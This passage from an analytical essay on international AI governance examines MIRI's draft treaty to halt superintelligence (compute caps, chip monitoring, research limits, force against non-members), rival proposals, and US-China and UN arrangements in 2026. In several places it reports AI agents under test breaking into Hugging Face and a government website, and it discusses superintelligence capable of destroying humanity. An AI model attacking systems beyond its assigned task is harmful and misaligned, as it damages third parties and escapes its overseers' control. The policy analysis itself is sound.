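How much power the authority needs depends on the governments' incentives. If restraint goes against their interests, as in the first table, someone has to punish them for racing. If they fear a shared disaster, they mainly need to know that others are keeping the agreement, which inspectors can check without an army. Such an agreement could also let states leave after giving notice, which would make it more fragile but much harder for anyone to turn into a tyranny.

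A race could also end in tyranny. Katzke and Futerman point out that a state would have to run a superintelligence project quickly and in secret, without public input. An international inspectorate that owns no powerful AI seems less dangerous than a government that has just won the race. However, if the international authority built superintelligence on everyone's behalf, as some people propose, it would have as much power as the winner of a race, and the objection that it could become tyrannical would be much stronger.

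### Would a temporary pause ever end?

Anyone who agrees to a temporary pause on AI should first find out who can end it, because the pause may be hard to lift. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission agreed to suspend commercial whaling and to review the decision by 1990. The ban is still in force because lifting it takes a three-quarters majority, which supporters of whaling have never had. It has been very good for whales, but Japan eventually left the commission and resumed commercial whaling in 2019.

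NDTV Profit reports that Amodei prefers checkpoints to an open-ended pause. Once a model reached a certain level of capability, its developer would need evidence of particular safety properties before going further. This gives companies a reason to do the safety work, but it only helps if someone can pass the test. Researchers still understand little of what happens inside large models, so a strict enough standard would amount to a ban, and a vague one would let every model through. The Korea Times reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution but share no common benchmark.

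A simpler safeguard is an expiry date, like the one suggested earlier for a public vote against AI. But if one government changed its mind, an international pause might end while the danger remained, so it seems reasonable to make renewal fairly easy.

### Is AI an ordinary technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the assumption behind most of these proposals. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to unfold over decades, because businesses and institutions change slowly. They think governments should concentrate on resilience, or preparing to limit harm and recover from it. They oppose efforts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because such limits are hard to enforce and partly because everyone would then depend on a few companies not to fail.

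Much of what happened in 2026 fits this view. Hugging Face recovered, and defenders can fix flaws that researchers find in widely used software. Resilience also helps whether or not a treaty succeeds, and a country can improve its hospitals' security without a rival's permission.

But slow adoption does not protect people from systems that cause harm before anyone adopts them. A company was still testing the agents when they attacked Hugging Face. Resilience also works only if people survive the first failure and keep enough control to learn from it, which supporters of coordination doubt.

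The two approaches often require the same measures, such as prompt accident reports. They conflict most over open-weight releases, which help defenders but cannot be undone. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace of change, a narrow limit on the most capable systems should do fairly little economic harm, because businesses would still have years of work to do with existing models.

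## What would an agreement contain, and what have governments accepted?

Even a narrow limit on the most capable AI systems needs a numerical threshold, a way to check compliance and a rule for changing the threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the most detailed attempt to write these down. It would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI. Governments have accepted nothing close to it. By late 2026 they had a scientific panel, two sets of talks, a voluntary accord and one unwritten understanding about military AI.

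### The caps on training

The draft treaty defines superintelligence as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict before training whether a model will have that ability, so Scher and colleagues limit the amount of computation instead. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication.

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
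|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, when training an existing model further | Banned |

The main cap is low enough that nobody could legally train DeepSeek-V3 again, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025 and took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap. People could keep using these models, but the lower limit on further training is meant to stop anyone from improving them much. The treaty's technical body could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars, unless the United States or China objected.

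### Finding the chips

Under the treaty, any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored site within 120 days. Private owners could keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, but the owners of small clusters might have to move them to a bigger site and use them remotely. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

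The number 16 comes from the training caps. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so someone with a small hidden cluster would struggle to break the main cap. But the same chips would reach the 10²³ limit on further training in about ten weeks, so the treaty would be noticeably worse at stopping people from secretly improving a powerful open-weight model.

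It would also be hard to find every cluster of that size. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. To find the smaller sites, they rely on sales records, domestic police and whistleblowers. The treaty would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. This could work well where a government wants to find the chips, but less well where it is hiding them.

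### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors would monitor the declared sites in person, with cameras, and by measuring power use. They could also rerun a sample of the owner's declared work. Training a model requires chips to exchange data much faster than running one does, so slow connections between chips could prevent large-scale training while allowing finished models to run. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

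For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, developers would have to show inspectors all their code and training data, and hand over copies of the model on request. The Chatham House paper discussed earlier argued that China cannot accept such inspections. Scher and colleagues try to make them more acceptable by forbidding inspectors from taking data off-site, but inspectors could still remember a clever method they had seen.

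A member could also ask for a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But each inspection would need the approval of both the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on its satellites and spies, which the treaty would forbid members to obstruct.

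One of the draft's assumptions now looks weaker. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that running existing models would do little to bring superintelligence closer, so inspectors could concentrate on training. A year later, Dario Amodei warned that AI had begun to speed up its own development. If he is right, inspectors would also have to monitor what people do with finished models, which Scher and colleagues admit would be more invasive and might become impossible.

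### Limits on research

The caps would not work for long if researchers kept finding ways to train models with less computation. If the amount needed fell by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval.

They therefore propose restricting research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The restrictions would also cover work on better AI chips and on ways to train a model across many scattered sites. Developers could do some of this work under supervision. The rest would be illegal to conduct, fund, teach or publish. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, would remain legal unless it advanced general abilities.

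Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but think they are necessary here. Their main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. They argue that enforcement is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, and perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. American and Chinese officials could interview these people and track where they worked.

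But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop an alternative approach unnoticed. This part of the treaty would be the most intrusive for individuals, and probably the hardest to verify. It may still be necessary, because a computing cap would gradually stop working without it.

### Who would decide?

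An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the treaty. It could act only if both agreed, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the limits for 30 days without waiting for the council.

Other countries could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote. The council could invite more countries to join. Until it did, two governments representing about a fifth of the world's people would set the rules for everyone else.

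Scher and colleagues justify this by pointing to who leads in AI, and to the speed and flexibility of having few decision-makers. Having so few is reasonable for tightening a limit quickly, but less so for ending the halt. Amendments would take effect as soon as the council agreed, so the United States and China could together decide to build superintelligence, and the other members could not stop them. The Superintelligence Statement, which Scher and colleagues cite, called for "strong public buy-in" first. The conditions they suggest for lifting the restrictions include years of success in alignment research and a globally monitored AI project, but not public support. A fairer version might let the council tighten the limits alone but require many more countries to approve loosening them.

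A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, which is standard wording in arms control. The agreement would add two non-standard conditions. The departing country would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and it would remain subject to attack if it then tried to build superintelligence.

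### Countries that never agreed

Members would refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to countries outside the treaty. If such a country seemed to be working toward superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans or appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, the treaty authorises "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres.

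The draft has several safeguards against abuse. An attack would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop. It could not use the attack to annex territory or change a regime. However, any one member could attack if it decided that the evidence was good enough, and the council would review the decision only afterwards. Other members would promise not to retaliate, but the country under attack would have made no such promise.

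Under ordinary treaty law, an agreement does not bind a country that has not accepted it. Scher and colleagues rely instead on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and argue that the speed and scale of the threat may justify acting first. But Article 51 refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about how early a country may respond to a threat. Bombing a data centre years before anyone could finish a superintelligence would require a very broad reading of self-defence.

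The moral argument for stopping a country without its consent is stronger than the legal one. Scher and colleagues point out that a few countries acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the world survived, whereas a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone. A country that built one would also be imposing a risk on people who had not agreed to it, and we do not normally need someone's permission to stop them from endangering others, even when they are using their own property.

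This works only if the danger is real, and the coalition would decide whether it is. The draft also treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Suppose a country outside the treaty trained a model with 2 × 10²⁴ operations to run its tax office. Training DeepSeek-V3 took more computation than that, and nobody thinks DeepSeek-V3 could destroy humanity, yet the coalition could treat the project as a threat to all life. Scher and colleagues set the caps low because nobody knows where the danger begins. That caution seems a fair reason for members to limit themselves, but it is a much weaker reason to bomb a country that never joined.

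The plan is still less objectionable than a pivotal act by one company. The coalition would publish its rules, follow them itself and own no superintelligence. Countries that joined could keep using chips under supervision. Some would join willingly, but if a government faced sanctions or bombing for refusing, its permission would mean little as consent.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty could help authoritarian governments, since it involves monitoring data centres and tracking researchers. They answer that the present course is worse, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. They also admit that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist, and that the United States would lose its lead under it.

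### Two looser designs

The inspection agency that OpenAI proposed in 2023 would let companies and open-source projects build models below a high threshold without licences or audits. Companies could start by following the agency's rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then adopt them. OpenAI also suggested that governments might merge the leading projects into one, or that developers might agree on a maximum rate of progress each year.

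Developers would need the agency's approval to deploy a system above the threshold. OpenAI did not say who would control the agency or whether any country would have a veto. Most of the powers it listed concern deployment and security, so they might not have stopped the unreleased model behind the Hugging Face attack. An inspection could have caught the problem, but only if inspectors had come at the right time.

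The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which OpenAI used as its model for the agency, is better at finding violations than at stopping them. North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA could report these actions to the Security Council but had no power to prevent them.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, sets out a broader plan. In a framework convention, countries first agree on general aims and then negotiate specific protocols. The ozone treaties worked this way. The 1985 Vienna Convention set no limits on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but countries agreed on limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol.

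Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest that an early protocol on safety could divide AI into four levels of risk. Low-risk AI would need no international rules, and higher-risk AI would need a licence based on common standards. Developers could build very high-risk AI only in a joint international laboratory. AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity would be illegal until sufficient safety measures existed. A council would make the political decisions, a scientific commission would advise it, and an agency would monitor compliance.

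| | MIRI's draft treaty | OpenAI's inspection agency | CIGI's framework convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must agree before a dangerous system is built? | The United States and China | The agency, at least before deployment | An international council |
| Who can block it? | Either of them | The agency | Depends on how the council votes |
| What happens to countries outside? | Sanctions, sabotage or force | Unclear | The rules should eventually cover them too |

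The framework convention is the most attractive of the three for poorer countries, because its main aims include sharing the benefits of AI and making decisions inclusively. Cass-Beggs and colleagues sensibly want rich countries to promise redistribution in advance, since people give up gains more readily before they have them. But decisions may take longer when more countries take part. Climate negotiators also began with a framework convention, in 1992, and global emissions have risen a great deal since.

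The framework convention also faces the problem of countries that refuse to join. A core group could adopt the safety protocol first, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues want it to apply to every country eventually, so that none can impose unacceptable risks on the rest. If one country held out, the others would face much the same choice as the members of MIRI's coalition. The joint laboratory would also raise the earlier worry about an international body with very powerful AI of its own.

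### What exists in late 2026

The table sorts existing arrangements by whether they offer information, consultation or a binding limit on what a developer or government may do.

| | Information | Consultation | Binding limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | A yearly report | No | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | Public discussion | Open to every UN member | No |
| White House accord | Outside audits of six companies | No | No |
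| US-China dialogue and alert channel | Testing methods and serious incidents | Between two governments | No |
| November understanding on military AI | No published text | Between two presidents | Claimed for some military uses, but unwritten |

### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created the panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and review existing research on AI's risks and benefits. Under the resolution, their annual report is meant to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can describe a danger but not tell governments what to do about it. The Dialogue brings together governments, companies, researchers and others. Its first two meetings are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body deals with military AI.

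When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. The United States has the most advanced AI companies, and although it lost the vote, the panel's reports cannot restrain those companies. Countries such as Nigeria and Bangladesh can at least question American and Chinese officials at the Dialogue, which MIRI's draft would not guarantee them.

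### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

An external auditor is a real improvement if it is independent and can publish its findings. But the accord still lets each company decide whether to release the systems it builds, and it gives no role to people outside the United States. The companies may have been willing to sign because the accord demands little of them. Only a month earlier, three of the signatories, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, had reportedly persuaded Trump to stop a proposed self-regulatory body.

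### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China began discussing safeguards for the most powerful models around Trump's visit to Beijing in May. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying America would put in place its own best practices and values and "then roll those out to the world". If he meant this literally, the rest of the world would receive the rules without helping to write them. Bessent also doubted that the talks would be happening if China were ahead.

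In September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. When Bessent described the plans on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be useful even without a treaty, because governments that test models in the same way can more easily agree on which ones are dangerous.

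If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, a quick warning through the alert channel might keep Beijing from mistaking an accident for an attack. Experts who spoke to VOA expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutdown. But a week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A warning also arrives after something has gone wrong, so the channel gives neither country any say over whether the other builds or runs a dangerous system.

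### The understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made by "SI" (super intelligence), the Trump administration's name for AI. VOA found no mention of this in the written statements released after the talks. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

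Bessent described the agreement in two ways, and the difference matters. As quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version would allow an AI to choose targets in a small skirmish. It might also allow this in a large war, as long as a general had ordered the operation to begin.

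Human involvement can also become a formality. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned in VOA that commanders under pressure may rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions a person must make. An officer with ten seconds to approve each of 200 targets, for example, would have little time to judge whether the machine was right.

This is the only one of the five arrangements that would forbid anything, and even an informal promise between two leaders can influence what their armed forces build. But without a text, neither side can show that the other has broken the promise. A slightly better precedent is from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of their meeting. That promise was narrower, and its scope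 was much clearer.

Military plans are moving toward more autonomy. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. The command could still keep people in charge of major operations, but the plans make it more urgent to define "major".

### Would either government slow down?

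On the day he met Xi, Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". He called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that he said needed careful management (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026).

After the summit, Trump sounded more open to rules. Frudd quotes him saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, provided the regulations did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. Trump also announced that the two had agreed on some "joint guardrails". His positions are compatible if he objects to global institutions but not to a deal with China. Like MIRI's Executive Council, such a deal would leave every other country without a vote, though it would presumably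 restrict far less.

China is publicly more supportive of international rules, but that does not mean it wants to slow down. At the Shenzhen summit, Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In 2025, China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and emphasised giving developing countries access to the technology. A government can support all of this and still build more powerful models as fast as it can. The *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, was hostile to Amodei's plan for a slowdown, although a newspaper's opinion is weaker evidence than an official refusal.

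Each government also has reason to doubt the other's intentions. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports that, the day before those restrictions, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains. Governments seem much more willing to agree to keep AI technology from rivals than to limit their own use of it.

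The first stage of MIRI's own plan for reaching a treaty is modest. Scher and colleagues imagine the American and Chinese leaders issuing a joint declaration that rules out certain uses of AI. Trump and Xi could complete part of this by publishing what they agreed in Shenzhen, and they were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

The same stage includes a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. That would be harder to agree on, because each side would want to know who had launched an attack. Frudd reports that Bessent blamed any AI-based attack on foreign models, which he called "predominantly Chinese". OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and an Australian government website that summer, so American officials would first have to admit that their own country's models can cause such incidents too.
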